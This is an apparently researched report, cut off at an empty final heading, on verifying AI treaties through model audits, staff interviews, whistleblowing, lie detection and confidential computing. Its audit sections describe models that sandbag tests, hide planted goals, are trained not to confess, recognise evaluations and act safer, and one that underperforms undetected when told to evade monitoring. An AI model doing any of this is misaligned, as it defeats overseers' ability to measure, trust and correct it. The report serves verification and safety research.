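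The auditors, also a team of three or four, first had 160 person-hours to read test transcripts, question the models and probe their activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models on up to sixteen worked examples. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

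Training was nevertheless the most useful method. Training on one worked example of a test question brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. An inspector may find it easier to measure what a model can do than to prove that someone hid it. That measurement may be enough if the treaty sets a limit on ability.

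A study with one team of auditors and so few models can't give reliable detection rates. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training might work less well on a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. On the other hand, they directly trained their models to sandbag, as a malicious developer would, which could make the sandbagging harder to detect than if it had arisen by accident.

### Success rates by tool and by training

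Human teams are slow, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an AI agent that can run the same audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in four ways, making 56 models, and trained all of them not to confess.

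The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questions a model at length and then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right.

| What the agent could use, besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
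| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| A second AI that starts the model's replies for it in many different ways | 51.6% |
| A second AI that gets the model to write the user's messages instead of its own | 53.2% |
| A second AI that gives the model many pieces of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through conversation alone. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of two versions of the model.

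This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, in which only the team limited to asking questions failed. Part of the explanation is that the agent used its tools badly. Models that it had adjusted to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those. More skilled auditors might get more out of internal access, but the result shows that access alone doesn't guarantee a better audit.

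The way the behaviour was planted made as much difference as the tools. The agent did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Across all the tools, it succeeded on 51.3% of audits of these models. It did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, averaging 22.2%. An inspector wouldn't know which kind of model she was auditing, and on the hardest kind, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary conversation. None beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

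The scoring is also generous, because it counts ten guesses as a success if any one of them is correct. A treaty council could do little with a list of ten possible goals, at least nine of them wrong. The real task could also be harder, because Sheshadri and colleagues note that a behaviour planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that developed gradually.

Newer methods do somewhat better. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, all from the same original model. They then trained a small add-on that makes these models describe their own behaviour, and attached it to models that weren't used to train it. With this add-on, the agent succeeded in 59% of AuditBench audits. The paper reports 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0%, which would reduce the lead to one percentage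 point.

They also applied the add-on to a copy of the reward-exploiting model that the four teams had audited. The copy's answers to 100 questions disclosed 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without the add-on. The answers never stated the objective behind these behaviours, which was to get high scores from reward models, so an inspector would still have to infer it.

The method works best when the hidden behaviour is newer than the original model. In a test with two behaviours, the models described them in 22% and 26% of answers when researchers had added the behaviour afterwards, but in only 8% and 10% when the original model already had it. This matters for a treaty because a developer that trains its own model from the start may not have an earlier version without the behaviour to offer the inspector.

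*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven of the AuditBench models it tried. It had first screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their behaviour clearly and often, so the method's success rate on the six less obvious ones is unknown.

### Finding goals that aren't there

An auditor looking for a hidden goal may find one in an ordinary model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested this with an AI auditor that read a model's answers and either described its hidden goal or concluded that it had none. On the original Llama model, which had no planted goal, the auditor correctly concluded this between 8% and 53% of the time. The rate was lowest when instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal. The auditor then typically reported a plan to maximise user engagement,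 a vague goal that would fit almost any chatbot.

A treaty body would risk making a false accusation each time it audited an honest developer. Suppose it audits 100 models, five of which have a hidden goal. If the audits catch 59% of the models with hidden goals and wrongly accuse 47% of the rest, they produce about three correct accusations and 45 false ones. These rates are the best results from two different experiments, so the calculation is only an illustration. But it suggests that an accusation based on such an audit should lead to further checks before any sanctions.

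### Systems that recognise a test

All of these audits treat a model's behaviour under examination as evidence of its behaviour elsewhere. That evidence is getting weaker, because models are increasingly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell if records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each company's series of closed models, the newest scored highest.

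Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they act differently as a result. Other experiments show that they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, including whether it was in a test, and decreased when they added reasoning about being in a test. This means the model's awareness of being tested was making it look safer than it was.

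Developers report the same problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about how they tested a model:

- For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the share of cases in which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Li and colleagues.
- Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 says so significantly more often than earlier models did.
- Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, doesn't always say so when it has noticed, as Anthropic found by studying its internals. An auditor who only reads the model's written reasoning will therefore underestimate the problem.
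- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI also found that Astra could underperform on tests undetected when researchers told it to evade monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often generated statements that it was being tested.

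More realistic tests can help by being harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI has tried replaying real users' requests to a new model before release. According to OpenAI figures reported by the South Korean news site Digital Today, GPT-5.2 recognised conventional tests as tests with a probability of 99.72%. For replayed requests, the probability was 5.12%, almost the same as the 5.38% probability that it mistook real use for a test.

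A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Say an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the hospital model has a hidden goal. To keep things simple, assume that a model with such a goal always misbehaves unless it recognises the test, and that a model without one always passes. If the model recognises tests 99.72% of the time, a pass lowers her estimate from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.9972) / (0.1 × 0.9972 + 0.9) ≈ 9.97%.

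She has learned almost nothing from the test. If the model recognises the test only 5.12% of the time, the same pass lowers her estimate to about 0.6%.

Replaying requests wouldn't be enough to verify a treaty. The company would supply the requests, so the inspector would need independent evidence that they were genuine, such as fingerprints of the site's traffic. And if the hospital model misbehaves only on a military network, a year of hospital questions might not trigger the misbehavior.

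### How far an auditor has to trust the developer

Audits also differ in how much they take on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which requires less trust than the one below:

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company says | Possible now, with early pilots complete |
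| AAL-2 | Several months, $1 million or more | The company isn't actively deceiving her, and the parts she samples are typical | By mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one of the auditors is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks, and well-studied cryptography is sound | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

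At AAL-1, an auditor questions several versions of a model and reads a limited number of internal documents. She can find dangerous skills that show up in standard tests, but not deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, she also interviews staff, repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that she is examining the model actually in use. She can then find carelessness and selective reporting, but would probably miss a determined fraud or a secret training run. At AAL-3, she has access to every model and the authority to investigate anything, and should uncover most concealment.

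AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade", is the only level designed for a developer that will use every opportunity to cheat. It would need hardware that proves what it has run, logs that reveal tampering, and laboratory tests that destroy sample chips to look for hidden changes. Several independent teams would make unannounced visits, and employees could earn rewards for reporting undeclared computing. Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026, and their late-2027 date depends on significant investment starting soon.

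Outside scrutiny in practice can be more limited than AAL-1. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. This was an investigation of one incident, not a full audit, but it shows how much control a company can keep over what outsiders see. Auditors who work inside a company for longer might see more.

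Most of the extra requirements at the higher levels guard against a dishonest company, and would make it very hard to hide a training run or swap one model for another. An auditor would still have no reliable way to find a goal that the model conceals, because even with unlimited access to the weights, her tools would be like those used in the blind audits. An honest developer could therefore pass an AAL-4 audit while running a system whose goals neither it nor the auditor understands.

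### Proof instead of inspection

Better access can't help much when the people on both sides are equally ignorant. Some rationalist researchers doubt that any reviewer could ever know enough to approve a superintelligent design. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose a way around this, which is to replace inspection with mathematical proof. In outline, it would work like this:

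1. People write down, in a formal language, a property that the system must have.
2. A powerful AI writes a program together with a proof that the program has this property. If a neural network has learned something useful, the AI first extracts it and rewrites it as ordinary code.
3. A short, simple program checks the proof.
4. Hardware refuses to run any program that lacks a valid proof.

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a rival state could run the checker itself and wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. If the proof covered the right property, it would hold regardless of whether the developer was lying, how the system behaved in tests, or whether anyone understood the code.

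The main objection is that nobody knows how to write down the right property. A precise rule could forbid the hospital model from ever recommending more than the maximum dose in a given table, but a model that obeyed it could still recommend a permitted dose of the wrong drug. To rule out harm to patients in general, someone would have to define harm and describe patients, diseases and hospitals mathematically. The proof would then apply to that description, and any mistake in the description could let the system harm patients while obeying the rule.

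Even with the right property, step two is far beyond what researchers can do with today's models. Casper and colleagues cite thorough explanations of how networks perform simple tasks, but describe extending this work to large models as an open challenge. Proof is more realistic for small programs with precisely defined jobs. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues already call for formally verified software to record where a developer's data and models came from.

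## Embedded auditors, interviews and whistleblowers

An auditor can't examine a model that the developer never hands over, or research that hasn't produced a model yet, but the people doing the work know about both. Three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose therefore rely mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

A large project has many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and the developers' lists probably leave out builders, maintenance crews and suppliers. If the hospital company used its eighty unexplained days for a banned run, the engineers would know. The technician who replaced a supposedly idle chip or the accountant who paid the electricity bill might know too.

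If each person who knows about a violation independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is about 78% when 300 people know and 14% when 30 do. The 0.5% is invented, and a state that picks loyal staff and watches them closely would lower the real chance.

### Research that needs few chips

Witnesses matter most for monitoring research, because ideas leave fewer physical traces than data centres. If every new idea needed a huge experiment, the MIRI draft's limits on chips would be enough to enforce its research ban. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much computing power past ideas had needed.

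Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 improvements to pre-training that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers had published extensive details. For each one he went back to the original paper, added up the FLOP of every model trained for its experiments, and worked out how fast the hardware was. These are four of them, with the hardware converted into H100s:

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP used | Hardware, in H100s |
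|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | The network structure behind most language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a training run across many chips | Negligible | 51 |

The MIRI team estimates that 16 H100s could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in about forty minutes. A quarter of the 36 innovations used hardly any compute, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without training a whole model. Some still need many chips at once, as ZeRO did.

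Barnett concludes that a cap of eight H100s would have prevented only about half of the innovations. Aaron Scher reads Barnett's chart as showing that about two-thirds of them needed less hardware than 16 H100s, the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters, and that about two-thirds used less than 10²² FLOP. If he is right, the draft's chip controls would have stopped only about a third of this research.

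The study probably understates how much computing research takes. Barnett counted the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed ideas and much of the later work to confirm that a method still works in a large model. He also had no data on closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and left out post-training. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would use them more carefully. The computing used per innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used a negligible amount. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and chip limits will stop more research. But part of the growth may reflect researchers now having more chips.

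The need to confirm ideas at scale helps the verifier somewhat. The draft allows only approved techniques in monitored runs above 10²² FLOP, so a secret team couldn't use those runs to find out whether its new method works in a bigger model. It would have to use hidden chips or risk using a method it hadn't tested at scale.

### Keeping track of researchers

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors to six published models and raised the total to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. They think the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds, but the evidence is thin. It consists of common belief and an interview in which David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI lab, put the number of people he would trust with a giant computing budget at "sub-150". About 70,000 people attend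 the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

Under the draft, the treaty body would sort restricted research into banned work and work that may continue under monitoring. Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields. The United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Under the version on If Anyone Builds It, the two countries would also monitor the former researchers' whereabouts. The less intrusive measures have a precedent. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center kept former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful projects so they had less reason to sell their skills.

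Annual interviews would require a manageable number of staff. If two interviewers spent two hours a year with each of 5,000 people, the interviews would take 20,000 staff hours, or about twelve full-time staff. Preparation and translation would multiply this, but interviewing even 70,000 people would be possible.

Scher guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the current rate. The computing needed for a given level of ability would then fall about 1.4-fold a year instead of threefold, and a tenfold fall would take more than six years instead of about two. This would slow progress a lot but not halt it, and Scher calls the figures uncertain gut estimates. He also acknowledges that the MIRI team does not yet have a workable definition of restricted research, so an honest researcher can't be sure whether she has anything to report.

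### Resident auditors

Scher takes American nuclear power plants as a model, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors on site. If OpenAI stopped developing new models under a treaty and only sold products based on old ones, American and Chinese auditors would work in its offices and check that nobody had returned to the banned research. A resident auditor can notice things that a visitor would miss, such as which team keeps getting more chips. But she can check only the parts of the organisation that she can see, so even a clean report from her can't rule out banned research elsewhere, such as in a government laboratory in another city.

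Two companies are now trying a voluntary version. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic has so far gone further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company announced the arrangement on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.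 Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks of its architecture because the evaluators may also work for competitors. That restriction is understandable for a company, but a treaty inspector who couldn't see the architecture couldn't confirm a central part of the declared design.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access, or closer ties to the company. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

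OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, though a second assessment may follow |
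| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety group, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but notes that none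 of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Apollo also can't publish what it learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under a treaty, this rule would suppress the statements that matter most, because a lying developer would never confirm them. As a partial remedy, Apollo negotiated the right to say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the arrangement. A treaty could go further and count a refusal to confirm as grounds for an inspection.

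Employees also have to feel safe talking to the auditors. In October, OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, auditors learn less from employees who are afraid.

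### Interviews without managers present

If an interviewer questions employees separately, everyone on a team with a false training log would need to remember the same invented details. METR already uses interviews, and its review of a 2025 Anthropic risk report drew on conversations with key employees. However, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

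Staff can also be honestly mistaken. In a later review, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of the company's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the general difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Staff can more reliably answer questions about events, such as which chips were running in March, than questions about how much a tool has sped up their work.

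A government can make interviews worthless by sitting in on them, or by deciding who attends. The MIRI draft has a weakness here, because it lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects her from pressure by foreign officials, but she could hardly report her own government while it was listening. METR has asked AI companies to allow private interviews, and Baker and colleagues have worked out how these could take place between hostile states:

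1. The verifier guards a building near the developer's offices. Employees talk there in person, since encrypted messages don't help someone whose computer or room is under surveillance.
2. The developer sends all relevant employees at regular intervals, and every visit lasts equally long, so that nobody can tell from the schedule who reported something.
3. Each employee reads the parts of the declaration that concern her own work. Representatives of both sides are in the room, but neither can see the screen.
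4. A hash check confirms that she is reading the same declaration that the verifier received.
5. She tells the verifier whether it matches what she did.

An engineer who doesn't know about a violation can still expose it in an interview by saying that the declared code isn't the code she wrote. The developer might leave the most important people off its staff list or send impostors. To detect this, the verifier could compare the list with publications and social media, and check whether each person knows what someone in that job should know. Interviews won't expose a violation if everyone who knows the truth is loyal enough to lie.

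### Protected and rewarded reporting

A whistleblower can tell the verifier where to look, so she doesn't have to use one of her 20 yearly inspections on a guess. The MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations in good faith, along with their families. It would cancel any non-disclosure agreement that prevented such reports, set up anonymous channels, and make retaliation a breach of the treaty. Countries would also offer asylum, as the United States did for Soviet defectors. Scher and colleagues note that existing nuclear safeguards offer an informant no such protection from her own government.

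Existing laws protect only some of these people. California's SB 53 bars the developers it covers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre technician would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also requires the largest companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act, including those who work for contractors and suppliers. In 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

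These laws are written for whistleblowers who trust some domestic authority. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. It would not protect an engineer who told a Chinese inspector about a secret American government project, and the engineer might be prosecuted. The treaty would therefore need its own whistleblower protections, written into each country's law, but a government hiding a violation would have a strong reason to ignore them.

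Money might persuade some people to take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, and Baker and colleagues report that it awarded $600 million in 2023. They suggest paying only when the verifier can independently confirm the claim, to discourage false accusations. Scher and colleagues leave rewards out of their draft and warn that governments may see them as paying citizens to betray their country. Governments may object to asylum for a similar reason, but without it few people in an authoritarian state would dare to come forward.

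### Intelligence agencies

National intelligence agencies don't need the suspected state's cooperation, and they may be able to read a project's own records. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from these agencies.

The MIRI draft would have countries share what they learn with a joint office, and would forbid deliberate concealment from satellites and other remote sensing. The ban on concealment is useful mainly because a state caught hiding something would already be in breach. A careful state could still keep a secret project small and vet everyone in it, so a lack of intelligence reports is weak evidence that no such project exists. When an agency finds something, it may be unable to show the proof without exposing its source, leaving other countries to take a rival's word for it. The draft requires strict confidentiality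 in the joint office for this reason. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has a strong interest in catching the other.

### Lie detection

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) raises lie detection as a possible aid to AI treaties. If it worked, a verifier could ask a few senior officials whether they knew of a secret project, instead of waiting for one of them to confess.

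The polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure, isn't accurate enough for this. The US National Research Council reviewed 57 studies in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). In the laboratory experiments, the median accuracy score was 0.86 on the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is guessing. Most of these studies tested people on a specific incident, such as a staged theft, and the council expected lower accuracy when an employer screens staff for unknown offences. It concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in security screening.

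The council's example shows why. It assumed a fairly generous score of 0.90 and a threshold that catches 80% of spies but also flags 16% of honest people. Suppose the verifier tests the 5,000 technical staff of the top AI companies, ten of whom are hiding a secret project. She would flag eight of the ten, along with about 800 honest employees, so only one accusation in a hundred would be right. With the council's stricter threshold, she would accuse about 20 honest people and catch only two of the ten.

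Brain scans don't yet reliably detect lies. *Functional MRI-based lie detection* (2014), a review by Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues, found that the brain regions that are more active during lying also take part in other mental work, so activity there isn't a clear sign of a lie. In a 2011 experiment by Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, scans identified every participant who was concealing something, but only 33% of them when they used countermeasures. If a state prepared its officials for questioning, they would presumably evade detection at least as often.

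Baker and colleagues think more reliable lie detection would strengthen interviews, but they don't recommend developing it, because it could be abused. A government could use it to question dissidents, or to find out which of its employees had spoken to the verifier.

### Fewer witnesses

All these methods become weaker as AI systems take over research. In the earlier example, cutting the project's staff from 300 people to 30 lowers the chance of a report within a year from 78% to 14%. AI could make such a cut possible well before it can do the whole job. METR criticized Anthropic's February 2026 report partly because its argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before full automation.

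Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require developers to train AIs that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this training, but the person who did so could become a witness. Baker and colleagues also expect any project to still involve some people, including its leaders, the staff who oversee the AI systems, and the crews who build and maintain the data centres.

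The maintenance crews who remain after the engineers leave may know much less than the engineers did. A technician at a secret site could still report that the site exists. At a declared site, a technician could report that the chips were in use, but might not know whether the AI systems running on them were answering questions for a hospital or designing a more advanced AI system.

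## Inspecting without exposing secrets

An inspector who can read the hospital model's weights can also copy them, and a copy is enough to run the model. A model with 500 billion weights fits on a one-terabyte drive. The training code would also help a rival build the next model. Even a count of chips has military value, because it shows how much computing a state could switch to war work and which buildings an enemy would have to destroy. A government that is keeping the treaty may therefore refuse an inspection, and the verifier then can't tell it from one that is cheating.

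### When no level of access will work

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a model of bargaining between two states to work out when this dilemma makes a treaty impossible. One state could arm in secret. The other can monitor it and, without a treaty, may respond by attacking or by arming too. A deal would save both of them the cost of that, but only if the monitor is likely enough to catch cheating that cheating doesn't pay. Slightly simplified, the condition is

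δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the new weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total saving from the deal, which the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw after a violation. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if it were punished and had no weapon, and k is the cost of the attempt. The factor δ is slightly below one because later gains count for less.

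Inspections must also be safe for the inspected state. If inspectors learn too much about its weaknesses, the monitoring state will gain more by attacking or starting an arms race than by keeping the deal. Inspectors therefore need enough access to deter cheating, but no more than the inspected state can safely allow. If deterring cheating requires more access than that, no deal is possible, even though both states would gain from one.

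Suppose everything the two states are arguing over is worth 100. If they fight now, the monitor ends up with 60 and the other state with 20, and the fight destroys the rest. With the new weapon, the other state could get 80. An attempt costs 1, and δ is 0.99. The model then gives these limits:

| Chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period | Detection chance needed, if inspections reveal nothing else | Highest value a fight can have for the monitor, with what inspectors have learned, before it breaks the deal |
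|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 75 |
| 20% | 44% | 69 |
| 30% | 78% | 63 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a shorter breakout time increases what inspectors need to see and reduces what the inspected state can safely show them.

Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming. This is encouraging for AI, where the temptation could be enormous. But they assume that a state can always prove it isn't arming by being transparent enough. That is plausible for chips, but much less so for a model's hidden objective, which an auditor can miss even with full access to the weights.

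Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in several periods of history. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreements of the period limited only large warships, which spies could monitor. They also argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because it feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow the regime. If so, a treaty that treats refusing inspections as a breach will sometimes punish a state that has no banned weapons.

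### Where AI fits

Daley (2026) applies this reasoning to AI in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the security website War on the Rocks. He adds two variables from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. *Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to get closer, and when the technology is widely used, they see more that is unrelated to the treaty.

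| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Widely used? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in the 1970s | Yes | No | Limits, without on-site inspections |
| Warships between the world wars | Yes | Yes | Limits, which intelligence services checked from outside |
| Nuclear fuel production | No | No | Intrusive inspections of civilian plants |
| Anti-satellite weapons since the 1970s | No | Yes | No limits, despite three rounds of talks during the Cold War |

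AI models belong in the bottom row. The same weights can answer a nurse's question or help an officer pick targets, and hospitals, banks and armies all use the technology. Data centres are easier because they are large and visible, but Daley points out that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

A limit on all large training runs, like the one in the MIRI draft, avoids part of this problem. The inspector has to establish how big a run was, but not whether it was for a hospital or an army. Integration is still a problem, though, because the building where she collects evidence also contains other people's secrets.

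### Confidential computing

Instead of showing the inspector the secrets, a machine could examine them and release only the result. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose confidential computing for this, and some leading AI chips already support it. A test of the hospital model might go like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret key, the *root of trust*, which nobody should be able to read or copy.
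2. The company and the inspector agree on a test program, and each reads the shared code.
3. The machine loads the program, takes its fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with the secret key. Both sides check the signature, which shows from a distance that a genuine chip has loaded the agreed program. This step is called *remote attestation*.
4. The company sends its weights and the inspector sends her questions, both encrypted so that only this machine can read them.
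5. The chip runs the test in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't look into.
6. The machine releases the result and the fingerprints of the files it used. The inspector checks that the fingerprint of the weights matches the one the company handed over earlier.

The inspector learns how the model scored without seeing the weights. The company never sees her questions, so it can't train the model on them.

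A test's result can also leak secrets. A dishonest inspector could write a test whose "score" consisted of digits copied from the model's weights. The company can reduce this risk by reviewing the test's code and allowing only a pass or a fail as the result. But the inspector wants to hide some of her test material, and anything she hides is harder for the company to check.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the method with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Falcon, Wagh and colleagues) describes the small-scale test, which ran on cloud infrastructure. (An enclave is the protected area in step five.) The aim was to keep the developer's model private from the evaluator and the evaluator's test material private from the developer.

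The pilot tested whether the method was practical for partners who wanted it to work. Under a treaty, the method would also have to withstand a state that owns the machine and wants to break in. OpenMined has since gone beyond the pilot. Its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* announces a test in which neither side was meant to see the other's secrets. NIST, the American standards agency, plans to use the same software in its work on evaluations.

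### A chip that both sides can trust

All of this depends on the chip being trustworthy. A manufacturer that kept copies of the secret keys could sign false statements, and a hidden circuit could leak the weights. China would have to trust a chip from Nvidia, or the United States would have to trust one from Huawei.

Harack and colleagues see no way to settle this by inspecting finished chips. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. In theory, inspectors could map them by imaging each layer under a microscope and then removing it, but this destroys the chip. No one can prove that two chips are identical either, so finding nothing in a sample doesn't rule out hidden circuits in the other chips. If one chip in 1,000 contained a hidden circuit, inspectors who destroyed 100 chips would have a 10% chance of finding it. Those chips would be worth about $3 million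 if they were H100s, at the price in the MIRI draft. Sampling works better if cheating requires altering many chips.

Both sides could instead watch the chips being made. But chip makers such as TSMC and designers such as Nvidia owe their lead partly to trade secrets, which the observers might learn.

The chip's owner is also a threat, because it can attack the hardware in private for as long as it likes. According to Harack and colleagues, Nvidia's confidential computing on the H100 generation of chips isn't designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

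### Three ways round the problem

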